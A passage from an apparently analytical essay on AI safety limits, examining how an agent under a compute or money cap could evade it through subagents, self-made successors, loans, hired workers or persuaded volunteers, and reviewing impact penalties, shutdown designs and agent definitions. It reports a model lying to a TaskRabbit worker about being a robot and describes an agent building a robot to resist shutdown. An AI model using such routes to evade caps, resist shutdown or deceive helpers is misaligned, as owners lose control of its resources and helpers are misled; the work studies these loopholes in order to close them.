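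The limits that hold up better against subagents are less useful to designers in other ways. Penalties on losses alone failed to protect the off switch in Turner and colleagues' tests. The inaction baseline also holds up better against subagents, but in the same tests an agent using attainable utility with that baseline undid its own good work, like the agent that puts the vase back.

It is less certain how far the result extends beyond the grid. With many test goals, A would have to build a subagent that leaves its score on every one of them almost unchanged. Armstrong holds that his mathematics is general. He says he found ways to program such subagents himself and that a capable agent would have many more. He adds that the penalty needn't be zero, only lower than the penalty for doing the job without a subagent. This makes a suitable subagent much easier to build. Still, Armstrong designed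 both the worlds and the tricks by hand, and the example doesn't show how often a trained agent would discover such a trick.

### Could a penalty include what the subagent can do?

The obvious fix is to add the robot's power to the penalty, by measuring how well the robot could reach the red button if it tried. The designers would then have to define in advance what a subagent is and which policies it could follow. Armstrong replaces the robot with a boulder that A sets rolling down the corridor to the blue button. Momentum keeps the boulder on course as it passes the red button, much as the program keeps the robot on course. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south. The question may make no more sense for the robot, since A could build one that can only go straight.

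If A can alter itself, it can keep V low without a second object. It makes itself unable to turn while walking, so it can't turn aside to the red button as it walks down the corridor. Armstrong argues that penalizing an agent for its potential actions gives it a reason to restrict its own future actions. Using a subagent is a very flexible way to do that.

In the extreme case, A sits sealed inside a larger robot that has promised to obey A in circumstances that will never arise. The larger robot is really A with fewer restrictions. Any rule that identified subagents by their separate bodies or programs would also have to cover this case.

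### The replies

Turner, who sets out his own account of impact in the sequence *Reframing Impact*, replied to the teleporter example by calling the subagent problem the main open challenge in impact measurement. He thought it should be possible to define an agent's power cleanly, so he attributed the problem to a design choice rather than to the difficulty of specifying human values.

Another commenter traced the loophole to the term Q_i(s, ∅). The agent can build and release a subagent slightly worse than itself at test goal i, and the penalty won't change because the agent would still do better by pursuing goal i itself. Deleting the term would penalise the agent whenever anyone became good at goal i, which would give it a reason to hold people back. The commenter concluded that the penalty doesn't distinguish between humans and subagents. As an example of what was missing, he described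 a boy who breaks a vase. Whether the boy or his parents are responsible depends on many things, including the boy's age, and the commenter suspected that a robust measure would need some of that detail.

Turner disagreed, replying that simple measures already scale to complex environments and that responsibility is "a red herring in impact measurement". He may be right about impact. If designers could measure A's power properly, they wouldn't need to know whether A was to blame for Carl. But the owner of a budget has to attribute each compute-hour to somebody, so they can't ignore responsibility.

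A commenter on Armstrong's stepwise post defended the baseline using rollouts. Designers could choose test goals so that any subagent would achieve at least one of them. For example, they could reward reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed. Only the rollout with the subagent would earn this reward, so A would be penalised. Armstrong objected that this requires a general way to identify subagents, a problem he suspects is unsolvable. The commenter's argument is stronger on this point, because the designers need only recognise the starting state.

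Armstrong's other objection is stronger. The penalty for using a subagent has to be higher than the penalty for the alternatives, not just above zero. Designers want A to do some work, so they will set the penalty low enough to allow it, and a finely controlled subagent may incur a lower penalty than any safe way of doing that work. The commenter agreed that this comparison matters. The suggested test goal doesn't help with it, because almost any useful action also takes A out of the starting state.

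Armstrong also observed, and the commenter agreed, that creating a subagent in effect switches A from the stepwise baseline to the inaction baseline for the rest of the episode. The commenter added a reason why A might benefit from the switch, using the example of a car on a winding road. Letting go of the wheel at any bend would cause a crash, so the stepwise baseline with rollouts treats ordinary steering as a large effect and penalises it repeatedly. The inaction baseline doesn't, so an agent with a lot of steering to do may reduce its penalty by having a subagent do it.

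In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) accept Armstrong's main results but treat the subagent as a symptom of a broader problem, because the agent could also persuade a human to do its bidding. On that route, which is route 5 in the archive example, the agent builds nothing that anyone could detect.

They also qualify the favourable result for limits on losing power. A subagent doesn't break relative reachability directly. But if it lets the agent become very powerful, the agent can do drastic things and still keep every option open, because a powerful agent has many ways to get from one state to another. Extra power also helps an agent get round twenty billion questions, though they think it helps less.

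In one newer design in their review, the penalties over a whole run add up to a total that depends only on the final state and the baseline. The design compares features of the world, so if the baseline is fixed at the start, it shouldn't matter who brought about the final state. But the penalties would still miss anything a helper did after the run ended.

### The cap is indexical too

The cap c_A ≤ B sets a maximum on what A uses but no minimum. In Armstrong's table it would belong in the bottom row, with the limits on gaining power. A minimum would be harder to get around through a helper. If the owner required A to keep at least 200 dollars in its account, money in a helper's account wouldn't count towards the 200.

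The boulder example also applies to the cap. A's successor doesn't need to have goals or make choices. A simple program that goes through the archive page by page is enough, and a definition of "subagent" that required goals would exclude it.

The cap is easier to evade than the attainable utility penalty because A can keep control of its successor. V includes whatever A could have done by giving orders, but c_A records only what A actually uses. A also doesn't have to protect its score on a long list of test goals.

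Under a cap on actual use, A gains nothing by restricting itself. An agent that can't turn left has less potential power, but it still uses as many compute-hours per page. To get past the cap, A needs something outside itself to do the work.

The choice of baseline would matter for any ledger that tried to count the successor's hours. Suppose that, each hour, the ledger counted against A only the difference that A's latest action made to everyone's computing. It would count the start of the successor and nothing after that, because the program would keep running whether or not A did anything else. With rollouts, the ledger would include a forecast of later computing, so all 900 hours would count against A when it started the successor, provided the forecast was right.

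An owner could also drop the subscript from c_A and limit the computing that anyone does on the archive, compared with a world in which A was never turned on. If nobody else would have translated the archive, route 1 would then count as 1,000 compute-hours against a budget of 100. Twenty billion questions follows the same pattern, since it ignores the AI's own electricity use and measures the county's, while c_A does the reverse.

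Such a limit has to measure something that the extra work noticeably changes. An extra 900 compute-hours would be too small to notice on a county's electricity bill, so the owner has to count the hours spent on the archive in particular, which is possible because the archive is a single, recognisable job. If A's task were to earn as much money as it could, the owner would again need an attribution rule, to decide which of the world's computers were working towards that goal. A limit on the world can also miss effects that build up across several systems. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a series of AIs, each low-impact by its own penalty, could have a large impact together. They suggested making each AI indifferent to the others, but called this a patch for one issue and not a general solution.

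## Could a specification simply forbid subagents?

An owner could try to avoid measuring indirect resources by adding a clause to the specification that forbids A from creating or using a subagent. If the clause worked, c_A ≤ B would be enough, because nothing except A would be working on A's goal.

To check such a clause, a verifier needs a test S(x) that gives a yes or no for anything x that A might build, hire or persuade. The clause forbids every x that meets the test and permits everything else, so an agent that would gain from a helper has a reason to look for the most useful x that fails the test. Armstrong complains that an imperfect definition becomes an excuse to create a subagent that skirts its limits. The agent will look for cases the definition gets wrong, so even a definition that is right 99 times in 100, which is good enough for most purposes, may not be enough here.

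In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues make a similar objection to penalties. A corrigible system is one that cooperates when people try to correct it or turn it off. One obvious design adds penalties to the agent's goal for actions such as deceiving the programmers, blocking the off switch, or building new agents that have no off switch. They argue that a penalty leaves the motive in place, so the agent has a reason to search for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They consider it dangerous to run that search even if the designers expect it to find nothing. They compare adding penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread.

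### What would the definition have to cover?

*The subagent problem is really hard* lists several borderline cases. Each has a version in the archive example:

- **A corporation.** A pays a translation company that existed before A did.
- **Scattered code.** A thousand small programs on different computers each translate a few lines and occasionally exchange messages.
- **An employee.** Someone translates for wages and doesn't care about the archive.
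- **A persuaded person.** A volunteer works for nothing because of a letter from A.
- **An idea that spreads.** A publishes one post that turns translating old documents into a popular hobby. Most of the people who take it up have never heard of A.

(Armstrong adds a pile of rocks with water running through it, which could be a piece of art or a slow computer.)

A narrow definition, such as "a program that A starts", covers only the scattered code. It may miss even that if the verifier examines one program at a time, because each piece does little on its own. A broad definition, such as "anything that works towards A's goal because of something A did", covers all five cases. But it would also forbid A from publishing a good translation, because a reader might be inspired to translate the next page.

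One commenter on the post remarked that "agent" is a role and not an identity. The hired translator is an agent only during working hours, so a list of forbidden people and programs would be the wrong sort of rule. Another commenter thought it would be easier to ban only the creation of other superintelligences. Armstrong asked how anyone would do that. Such a ban also wouldn't help in the archive example, where a plain translation program is enough.

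The boundary is no clearer inside A. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller, with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The second agent is made of the same sort of parts as its surroundings and has no well-defined input and output channels. It may also start other optimisers as subroutines, sometimes by accident, because any search through a rich enough set of possibilities can find something that itself pursues a goal. A strict ban on subagents would therefore rule out some ordinary problem-solving within A's own 100 compute-hours.

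### Defining a subagent by the information it uses

Armstrong's best idea in 2015 was to define subagents as reactive intelligences that can plan. If one is present, random events that should have large effects will end up having small ones, as when a meteor heads for Earth and something diverts it. This definition would catch a powerful agent that protects its plans, but Armstrong found two problems with it. The AI could program its subagents not to react in the way the definition specified. There might also be an alien agent on an asteroid that takes over the solar system only if it detects no subagent on Earth, in which case signs of planning would appear exactly when Earth had no subagent.

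In a follow-up post in January 2016, he tried to measure how much information a helper processes. An agent called Clippy wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors. Opening one door seals all the others for ever. Clippy is about to go to sleep, but it can first program a simple robot to open a door. A few seconds after Clippy falls asleep, someone will announce where the paperclip is. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time, while one that acts on the announcement succeeds 100 per cent of the time. The difference shows that the second robot is processing information.

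Armstrong then adds a human guard. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, while a robot with a cannon has to see where the guard is standing. A robot with neither has to bargain with the guard or trick them, which takes far more processing. More guards and obstacles would give a finer scale, from a robot that carries out prepared actions to one that Clippy has moved into and fully controls.

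This measure handles the archive's successor better than a definition that requires goals does. The program reads pages that A has never seen and produces a different translation for each, so it scores well above a prepared action. Hired translators score higher still. But if Clippy had known before going to sleep that door 37 was the right one, it could have told the robot to open it, and the robot would have succeeded every time without processing any information. A loan, which is one of A's five routes around the cap, doesn't process any information either.

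The measure also includes many things that nobody would call a subagent, such as a spam filter or a machine that sorts letters. A cut-off high enough to exclude them would let A build one helper, or a thousand, just below it. Armstrong himself expected the idea to fail "without something more".

### Defining an agent by what would change its behaviour

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, offer what they call the first formal causal definition of agents. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

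Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. An experimenter now changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. A mouse that switches to choosing left has adapted to a change in what its choice leads to. To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments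 into an algorithm that finds the decisions in a system and the goals they serve. They prove that it gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally and that the experimenter can intervene on every part of the system.

The definition catches the translation company and the hired translator, who would both drop the archive if A stopped paying. But it misses the successor. If the owner lost interest in the archive, a simple program would carry on translating page after page. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat, which doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. It is also generally true of a system that has finished training and can no longer learn, so a fixed copy of A might not count as an agent. (A copy that can read about the change and adjust its plans would be harder to exclude.)

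Their remedy is to include the process that created the system. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and its designers are together an agent. Likewise, A and its program are together an agent. That is correct, but it still leaves no separate subagent for a ban to forbid.

The definition also includes people who have nothing to do with A, because it identifies agents and not anyone's subagents. The algorithm groups decisions by the goals they serve, and it can go wrong when two agents have the same goal. In one example, it treats a robot and the human it helps as a single agent because they share a goal. Kenton and colleagues count this as an error. An owner might welcome it for a copy of A, since the copy's hours would then count as A's. But the algorithm would also merge A with a volunteer who sincerely wants the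 archive translated, and even with the owner, while a contractor who only wants the money would stay separate, so the contractor's hours would not count as A's.

The result also depends on the choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system in which one component chooses actions and another scores them. A detailed model of this system shows two agents, while a coarser model shows one. A specification would have to fix the variables before anyone knew what A would build.

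### Three ways to do without a ban

The owner could restrict A's outputs to a specific set, which Armstrong lists as a way to stop an AI from creating subagents at all. For example, A might only be able to save translated pages in one folder. It then couldn't start a program elsewhere, pay anyone or borrow. The simple cap would work as intended, but A would translate only a tenth of the archive and have no use for its 1,000 dollars.

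People will still read those pages, and a translator's note could ask for volunteers. The designers may also have overlooked other channels. Soares and colleagues recall an experiment in which a program evolved designs for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A commenter on Armstrong's 2015 post proposed that the AI should ask permission before doing anything new, but someone would then have to define "new" and foresee what each request would lead to.

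Another option is to allow subagents on condition that they inherit the limit. Soares and colleagues ask for this in the case of shutdown: the agent's goal should give it reason to build subagents and successors only if they too obey shutdown commands. They then examine a design that fails to do so. The agent has a normal goal U_N and a shutdown goal U_S, and its overall goal is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button
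U = U_S + f if somebody does

where f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed], worked out separately for each thing the agent might do beforehand. The term f makes the agent expect the same score either way, so that it has no reason to pay to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is writing software to control heavy construction machinery. Software that ignores the button scores 100 on U_N, and software that obeys it scores 99 because it takes slightly more work. If somebody presses the button, machinery that keeps running scores −1,000 on U_S, and machinery that stops scores 0. For the software that ignores the button, f is 1,100, so the agent expects −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 when somebody presses it. For the software that obeys, f is 99, so the agent expects 0 + 99 = 99. The agent therefore writes the software that ignores the button,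 because f cancels out the damage, however large, and any saving in effort is enough to decide the choice.

Telling the agent to put preserving the shutdown behaviour above everything else doesn't work either, because it might then use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. Soares and colleagues leave open how much an agent should be willing to give up to preserve the behaviour. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports little progress since then on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible. Thorstad sets aside the requirement to preserve shutdown behaviour when he assesses how hard shutdown is, so his doubts about the shutdown problem don't settle whether that requirement can be met.

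A resource cap is harder to extend to an AI system's successors than a shutdown requirement. If system A makes nine copies of itself and all ten stop on command, everything stops. But if each of the ten keeps to A's cap, together they can use up to ten times A's budget. A's successors, and anything they build, therefore have to share A's budget rather than each receive one of the same size.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) tries to make inheritance happen by default. He would train an agent to have preferences only between futures in which it gets shut down at the same time. If it will be shut down on Friday either way, it can prefer translating more pages to translating fewer, but it has no preference between a future in which it runs until Friday and one in which it runs until Monday. He argues that, under some further conditions, such an agent is neutral,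 meaning that it never gives anything up to change when it gets shut down. Resisting shutdown almost always requires giving something up, so the agent almost never resists.

Thornley accepts that a neutral agent might build other agents simply to share the work, and that these might resist shutdown. He answers that an exact copy would have the same parameters and so would also be neutral. To remove the copy's neutrality while keeping its abilities, the agent would probably have to retrain it, and would then face the alignment problem that Salib describes. In an exchange with a reader, Thornley conceded that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create subagents that people can shut down. He added that a neutral agent wouldn't spend resources to hide a subagent that resists shutdown, so people would probably notice it.

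In one of his own examples, a neutral agent does build a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf. The agent earns 1 dollar in each of the first two periods. A coin toss then determines whether a third period would bring nothing or 3 dollars, and in the profitable case people will probably shut the agent down before it starts. The robot would resist in that case only. It raises the probability of a profitable third period from 0.1 to 0.4, while the probability of an unprofitable one stays at 0.5. A neutral agent ignores how likely it is to reach the third period and considers only what it will have earned if it does. Without the robot that is

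(0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = 2.50 dollars

and with the robot it is

(0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 ≈ 3.33 dollars.

If shutdown comes earlier, the robot makes no difference, so the agent builds it. Thornley doesn't expect this to matter much in practice, because the agent has to commit before the toss and a real robot would cost something.

The three approaches give different results for three possible helpers in the archive example:

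| Approach | An exact copy of A | A redesigned successor | A human contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted outputs | A can't start it without a way to reach other machines | The same | A can't pay, but may still be able to ask |
| Inherited limit | Obeys the rule, but needs a share of A's budget and not a second one | Obeys only if A builds the rule in | Accepts the limit by agreement, if at all |
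| Thornley's neutrality | Lets people shut it down, and still uses outside compute | May lack the neutrality | Has preferences of their own |

The bottom row does nothing about outside compute, but this isn't a criticism of Thornley, who designed neutrality for shutdown and not for resource caps. A neutral A still gets more pages translated if it starts a successor, no matter when A itself is shut down. But the redesigned successor is also a problem for his argument about shutdown. He assumes that an altered copy is hard to produce because it must keep the original's abilities. The archive needs only a program that translates, and A could write one from scratch or rent one. Such a program has no preferences about shutdown, and it may have no off switch that the owner can reach.

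### Can the ledger do without a definition?

The weighted cap, c_A + w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … ≤ B, doesn't mention agents. The spending x_j can come from a person, a company, a fixed program or a lender. Armstrong's rolling boulder would be no harder to include in the sum than his robot. The cap also makes it less important whether a copy counts as part of you. Demski and Garrabrant point out that you might control two identical copies or only one, depending on where you draw the boundary around "yourself". If the copy's hours have a weight of one, the total is the same wherever you draw it.

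The causal definition is more useful here if the owner applies it to A rather than to the helper. Kenton and colleagues suggest using adaptation to test whether a system is trying to influence something or merely happens to. If A would not have started the program had its pages not counted towards A's goal, then A started it for the sake of those 900 hours, and it doesn't matter whether the program is an agent. A would have published a good translation anyway, so inspiring that reader looks like a side effect.

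A would still have a reason to look for loopholes, this time by seeking out resources with low weights. But mistakes would usually cost less. Under a ban, a successor that narrowly fails the test can use 900 compute-hours that A never pays for. If the ledger gives those hours a weight of 0.7 when it should have been 1, it misses 270. (A rule that allowed only the weights 0 and 1 would bring the original problem back.)

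So attribution doesn't require a definition of an agent, although the owner still has to specify which process and accounts A starts with, and what counts as work on A's goal. The weights are harder to set for people than for programs. A copy of A runs only because A started it, but A's request may be only one of a volunteer's reasons for translating an old letter.

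## What should an agent be charged when people work for it, lend to it or give to it?

People can add to an agent's resources by working for pay, volunteering, lending money or giving it. The archive example already includes the loan of 5,000 dollars (route 3), the 40 hours of hired work (route 4) and the 300 volunteer hours (route 5). To cover gifts of money, suppose that A gets the 5,000 dollars from a donor instead of a lender.

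The owner could charge A the price it pays, the hours people work, the market value of the help, or the capability A gains. To compare these, suppose the archive has 10,000 pages, a person translates two pages an hour, the going rate is 15 dollars an hour, and the lender charges 1 per cent for the month.

| Relation | Price A pays | Hours worked | Market value | Capability gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
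| Paid work | 600 dollars | 40 | 600 dollars | 80 pages |
| Loan of 5,000 dollars | 50 dollars in interest | None | 50 dollars for a month's use | About 670 pages |
| Gift of 5,000 dollars | Nothing | None | 5,000 dollars | About 670 pages |
| Unpaid help | Nothing | 300 | 4,500 dollars | 600 pages |

(For the loan and the gift, the last column assumes that A spends the money on translators at 15 dollars an hour.)

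A money cap uses the first column, so it counts 600 dollars for the 80 pages of hired work and nothing for the 600 pages that volunteers translate.

### Borrowed and donated money

Interest is a poor measure of a loan, because A pays 50 dollars for the use of 5,000. The original ledger misses the loan altogether, because the month closes before repayment. The owner can close this gap by subtracting A's debts from its cash:

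charge = (cash − debt) at the start − (cash − debt) at the end

If A borrows 5,000 dollars and spends it, its cash is unchanged but its debt has risen by 5,000 dollars, so the charge is 5,000 dollars, five times the cap. When A repays the loan, its cash and debt fall together, so the only further charge is the interest. The other remedy, counting gross payments, would charge A twice for the same 5,000 dollars unless the owner excluded repayments.

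The formula has a flaw if A never repays. When the lender cancels the debt, A's debt falls but its cash doesn't, so the ledger credits A with 5,000 dollars of new budget. A cancelled loan is a gift, and the formula doesn't charge for gifts. When A receives and spends the donor's 5,000 dollars, its cash ends where it began and no debt remains, so the charge is zero.

The ledger will include gifts only if it counts everything A spends, wherever the money came from. Whether the owner should count gifts depends on the purpose of the cap. An owner who is worried about the bill loses nothing when A spends a donation. An owner who wants A to have little influence should count all the donated money A spends, and also money that A earns. Even then, a donor or lender could bypass A's account by paying the translators directly.

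### Pricing an hour that nobody paid for

The table prices volunteer work at its replacement cost, which is what A would have paid someone else to do it. One could instead use opportunity cost, which is what the volunteers give up. If they were all lawyers who could have earned 200 dollars an hour, the same 600 pages would cost A 60,000 dollars. Replacement cost suits a budget better because it depends on the help A receives and treats a volunteer like a hired worker who does the same job. But it requires a going rate, which some kinds of help don't have, such as introducing A to the librarian who keeps the archive.

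Counting hours avoids converting work into money. The owner could give A a separate budget of, say, 50 human hours a month, covering both paid and unpaid work. The hired work would fit within that budget, but the volunteers' work would come to six times the limit. But an hour counts the same no matter who works it, so A has a reason to look for the most skilled people it can persuade to help.

Both measures understate the help A gets when it needs a small task done that it can't do itself. Suppose half of the archive's scans are on a disk that isn't connected to any network, and a volunteer takes ten minutes to plug it in. The volunteer charges nothing and the work has a market value of 2.50 dollars, but it gives A access to 5,000 more pages.

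Only the last column of the table would show this, but capability is the hardest of the four to charge for. The owner would have to work out what A could have done without the help, and somebody restarting a router might use up A's whole budget. If particular errands are dangerous, requiring approval for them makes more sense than looking for the right charge.

### Have agents hired anyone?

The best-known case dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested it for dangerous abilities. In one test the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. According to OpenAI's system card, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people take on odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment.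 The worker then solved the puzzle.

A researcher did much of the rest, including suggesting TaskRabbit and operating the browser for the model. So the test is fair evidence that a model of that time could invent an excuse a worker would accept, but very weak evidence that it could find and hire a worker by itself.

Much of the manual work is no longer necessary. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets software search for people, post tasks and pay for the work. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The agent picks a worker or advertises a task, the site holds the payment, the worker sends back proof such as a photograph, and the site releases the money. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

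It is harder to tell how many of the site's customers are AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February 2026. The site's server gives each poster an identifier, and its prefix depends on how the poster connected:

- 204 tasks (67.3 per cent) came through the ordinary website.
- 52 (17.2 per cent) came through an API key, a kind of password for programs.
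- 47 (15.5 per cent) came through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools.

The last two groups total 99 tasks, or 32.7 per cent. Software sent these requests, but a person may have written the script or approved each post. An AI agent operating a web browser would look like an ordinary visitor, so the study's figure is a minimum for tasks posted through software. The share that AI agents chose to post could be higher or lower.

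Some accounts do look automated. One posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another, called "Cursor Agent", posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a program for writing code. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the developer may not have known about the posts, which would make this case very close to route 4.

The sample covers only the site's first two weeks, and 57.1 per cent of the tasks date from launch week. After that week, the share of tasks that came through software fell to 24.3 per cent. The median price was 25 dollars per worker, so A's 1,000 dollars would pay for forty single-worker tasks at that price.

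Workers may also not get the price that a listing offers. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, did it, and sent a screenshot, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Of 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no record of a hired worker. Mehta and Deshkumar see this as a sign that posters often take the work without paying, although some may simply have closed listings they no longer needed. When this does happen, someone who expected to be paid has worked for free, and nothing is counted against a money cap.

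### What workers hand over besides their time

Later listings include requirements that neither a price nor an hourly count would show. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings from 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements and other posts that contained no task left 779 listings. Two people independently coded what each task required of the worker, and a third settled their disagreements.

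Of these tasks, 48.5 per cent required some action in the physical world, 37.1 per cent required a photograph as proof, and 30.9 per cent required proof of identity. Almost a quarter required the worker to use or verify an account on another service. When a worker posts a message from a personal account, the ledger records a few minutes of typing but not the loan of an established identity that the client might not be able to get for itself.

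The site labels the customer as an agent or a bot in only 72 of the 779 tasks, posted under 20 displayed names. Three quarters of those tasks required physical action, compared with 44.7 per cent of the tasks with a human label. We would expect this difference if agents hired people to do what software can't, but the labels are unverified, much of the difference comes from a single category of fieldwork, and YeckehZaare doesn't treat it as confirmed. He also studied requests rather than finished work, and posters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks.

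Few jobs seem to get completed. In March 2026 Becher reported that RentAHuman had more than 590,000 registered workers, 11,300 active tasks and, by a co-founder's count, about 5,500 completed jobs, or about one for every 107 registered workers. By July the site claimed 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Its front page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles but doesn't give the number of completed tasks.

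The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that a WIRED journalist offered himself for 5 dollars an hour and earned nothing in two days. He also found human founders closely directing bots that were supposed to be autonomous. This doesn't make hiring difficult for an agent, since a surplus of workers favors the buyer and A needs only a few. But the number of sign-ups doesn't measure how much work people have done for agents.

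### Asking for money

The evidence on persuasion is better because researchers have tested it in controlled experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model with 18 professional fundraisers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children. Each of the 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and, after a text conversation, could donate any part of it to the charity. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

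People who talked to the fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable influence on a new donation. That hardly matters for an agent with a monthly budget, because one donation is enough.

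This experiment is still far from showing that a donor would give A 5,000 dollars. The researchers chose the goal and told the model which strategy to use. Participants gave to a well-known charity, out of a bonus they had only just received. At 21.3 pence per conversation, an agent would need about 4,700 conversations to raise an extra 1,000 pounds, and it would have to find the people first. Nobody asked the participants to work, so the experiment supports route 5 only indirectly.

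An earlier experiment in the same series suggests that it may help for an owner to cap how much A writes to people, and how fast. When trying to change people's political opinions, the AI beat elite debaters who had practised against it, but it lost its advantage when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. Hackenburg and colleagues think the unrestricted AI won because it could put far more claims into each conversation. If that also holds for requests for help, the cap would reduce what A can get from people, which a cap on money doesn't do. A would still be persuasive, since the restricted AI was about as good as the debaters.

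### Whose help is it?

A volunteer who reads A's letter may freely decide to spend an evening on the archive. One could say that the evening is then the volunteer's own contribution, and that A shouldn't be charged for it because that would treat the volunteer as a tool.

Criminal law gives this view some support, because helpers bear more responsibility for an act the more they understand about it. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers AI agents that hire people for tasks that turn out to be parts of a crime. He expects a worker's liability to depend on what the worker knew. Under the principle of the innocent agent, someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime is treated as having committed it directly, but a person who knows what is going on is liable for their own part.

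But the purpose of a budget isn't to assign blame. The hired translators also decide freely, and nobody concludes that the 600 dollars they were paid should be left off the ledger. A's goal still benefits from three more hours of work, even if the volunteer deserves all the credit for the evening. If the owner set the cap to limit how much effort goes into A's goal, willing help counts just as much as any other kind. An agent with a million well-informed and enthusiastic helpers would be very powerful.

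The objection is much stronger when nobody asked for the help. Suppose a thousand strangers hear about the archive and start translating. If their hours count against A's budget, the budget will run out and A will have to stop. An opponent could cause this on purpose, and A would have a reason to turn willing people away. The ledger should therefore include help only if it has some connection to A's conduct. How a person's free choice affects that connection is a separate question about causes.

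Even where A did ask, a helper's decision may be less free than it looks, most clearly when A has deceived the helper. If A falsely writes that the archive will be destroyed on Friday, the volunteers have agreed to help in an emergency that doesn't exist, and they may not find out. In the persuasion experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (the correlation was 0.05).

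Dependence is harder to judge. A worker with no other income can't easily refuse a task, and someone attached to a chatbot may find it hard to refuse its requests. Krook recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill man who told his AI companion that he planned to kill the Queen. It encouraged him, and the police arrested him, armed with a crossbow, in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. The case is extreme, and the chatbot had no budget, but it shows why "the person decided" may be an incomplete explanation.

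Helpers may also not know that their client is an AI. On RentAHuman, 300 of the 303 tasks in the February sample were labelled "human", including all 99 that came through software. Some people would refuse if they knew, but it isn't clear that many would. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Helpers still have a right to know who is asking, but their not knowing may not explain much of the help an agent receives.

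Workers not knowing the purpose of their work is probably a more serious problem. JURIST describes a hypothetical agent whose user has told it to find out everything about a person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when the person leaves a building, another to photograph an address, and a third to record which car is parked outside at night. Each worker freely agrees to a harmless errand, but none has agreed to stalk anyone, and only the agent and its user know what the errands are for.

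The owner should forbid A to deceive its helpers and charge their hours at the ordinary rate. If the ledger instead gave a higher weight to help obtained by deceit, an agent with money to spare could deceive people and pay the higher charge. Free consent makes the help acceptable, but A is still charged for it at the same rate as if it had deceived the helpers.

### When a purchase is only a purchase

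If A buys a dictionary for 30 dollars, it benefits from years of work by the people who compiled it. Charging A for those years would be absurd, because the compilers would have written the dictionary anyway, other buyers pay for it too, and the price covers A's share of the cost. The owner gave A 1,000 dollars so that it could buy things like this.

The hired work in route 4 is much the same, as long as 15 dollars an hour is a fair rate and the translators receive it. An owner who only wants to control costs then has no loophole to close. Adding the 40 hours to the money account as another 600 dollars would charge A twice for the same work.

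As with outsourcing in route 2, a purchase gets around the cap when the price leaves out part of the cost, or when the owner wanted to limit something other than money. Suppose A pays a worker 25 dollars to plug in the disk with the missing scans. The worker knows that the client is an AI and what the disk contains, and is happy with the fee. The ledger should record 25 dollars. But if the owner had kept the disk off the network so that A couldn't read it, no charge for the worker's time would have protected the disk.

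## Have AI systems drawn on resources they were not given?

Several AI systems have used resources that their owners didn't mean them to have. It is easy to confuse four different things:

- **Overspending.** An agent wastes a resource that it is allowed to use.
- **Acquisition.** An agent gets money, computing or access from outside because it helps with the task.
- **Sharing.** Agents with separate budgets work on each other's tasks.
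- **Escape.** An agent builds or starts a successor because its own budget is too small.

Only escape uses the whole loophole, as route 1 does in the archive example. The incidents below include overspending, sharing and some acquisition, but no escape.

### Cass and the paperclips

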